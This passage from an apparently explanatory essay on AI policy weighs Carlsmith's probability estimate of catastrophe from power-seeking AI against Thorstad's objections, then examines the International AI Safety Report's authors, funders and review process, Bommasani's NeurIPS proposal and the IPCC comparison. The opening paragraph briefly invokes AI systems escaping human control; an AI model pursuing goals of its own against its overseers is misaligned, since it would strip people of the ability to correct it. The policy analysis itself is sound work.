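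Carlsmith can also reply that he was estimating a probability, not offering a proof. He first put the chance of catastrophe by this route at about 5 per cent, and later at more than 10 per cent. Thorstad's objections are reasons to lower such an estimate, but they don't show that it should be close to zero. Thorstad concludes that governments' concern should match the strength of the arguments. Rules on cyberattacks and biological weapons don't depend on Carlsmith's argument, since people can misuse a model that has no goals of its own. His argument matters more for rules on loss of control, such as those in the EU's code of practice.

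### The International AI Safety Report

Governments could reduce these drawbacks by asking a wider group to assess the evidence. At Bletchley Park, 30 nations agreed to commission a shared review of what scientists know about the risks of advanced AI. Britain chose Yoshua Bengio to lead the review, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), and the country's AI Safety Institute provided the secretariat. An interim version came out in May 2024, and the full report was presented in Paris in February 2025.

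The full report had 96 expert contributors, including an advisory panel with members nominated by the 30 countries, the EU, the United Nations and the OECD. The contributors came from both networks. The writers included people from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Center for AI Safety, but also Deborah Raji, who had criticised the influence of Open Philanthropy's fellows. The report covered bias, privacy and jobs as well as weapons and loss of control. It made no policy recommendations, which separates evidence from advocacy more clearly than a think tank's briefing usually does.

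British taxpayers pay for the secretariat, so the project depends on one government rather than on a foundation. Some of the people involved also have private funders. Google has supported Bengio's institute, Mila. His newer non-profit, LawZero, started in 2025 with money from donors including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn. Ben Garfinkel, another writer, directed the Centre for the Governance of AI while it had Open Philanthropy grants. The group is large and has different funders, which makes it harder for any one funder to control the conclusions, though Bengio's choice of writers still matters.

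In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Rishi Bommasani (2025) considers the report the best available summary of evidence for AI policy. He helped write the report, so he is not a neutral judge, but he is clear about its limits. The report collects evidence and notes where scientists already agree, but it has no process for bringing them to agreement. Its sources don't have to be peer reviewed. Instead, the writers judge each source by its originality, impact, and openness about methods and opposing views. Much of the reliance on preprints therefore remains, but more people with different views check them.

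The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a stricter procedure. Governments and organisations nominate its authors, outside experts review several drafts, and authors use fixed terms for how likely a finding is. When they can't agree, they describe the competing interpretations. The main drawback is that full assessments take years. The AI report took about 15 months from the Bletchley summit to Paris, already a long time in a field where a model can be out of date within a year.

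Bommasani would assign consensus-building to NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference that drew more than 16,000 people in 2024. It attracts a much wider range of scientists than any policy institute but, as he acknowledges, depends heavily on money from the AI industry. Governments that chose it to escape the influence of foundations would have to guard against the influence of companies instead.

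The second International AI Safety Report appeared in 2026 with the support of more than 30 nations. It reported growing concern about deepfakes, biological weapons and cyberattacks, according to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* (2026). Ministers can use such a report to judge how strong the evidence is, with less risk of bias than if they relied on a single network. But officials in 2023 also needed people to test upcoming models and draft clauses for bills, which a report cannot do. Such a report also depends on research that other people choose to fund, and outside government, AI companies and a few foundations pay for most tests of frontier models.
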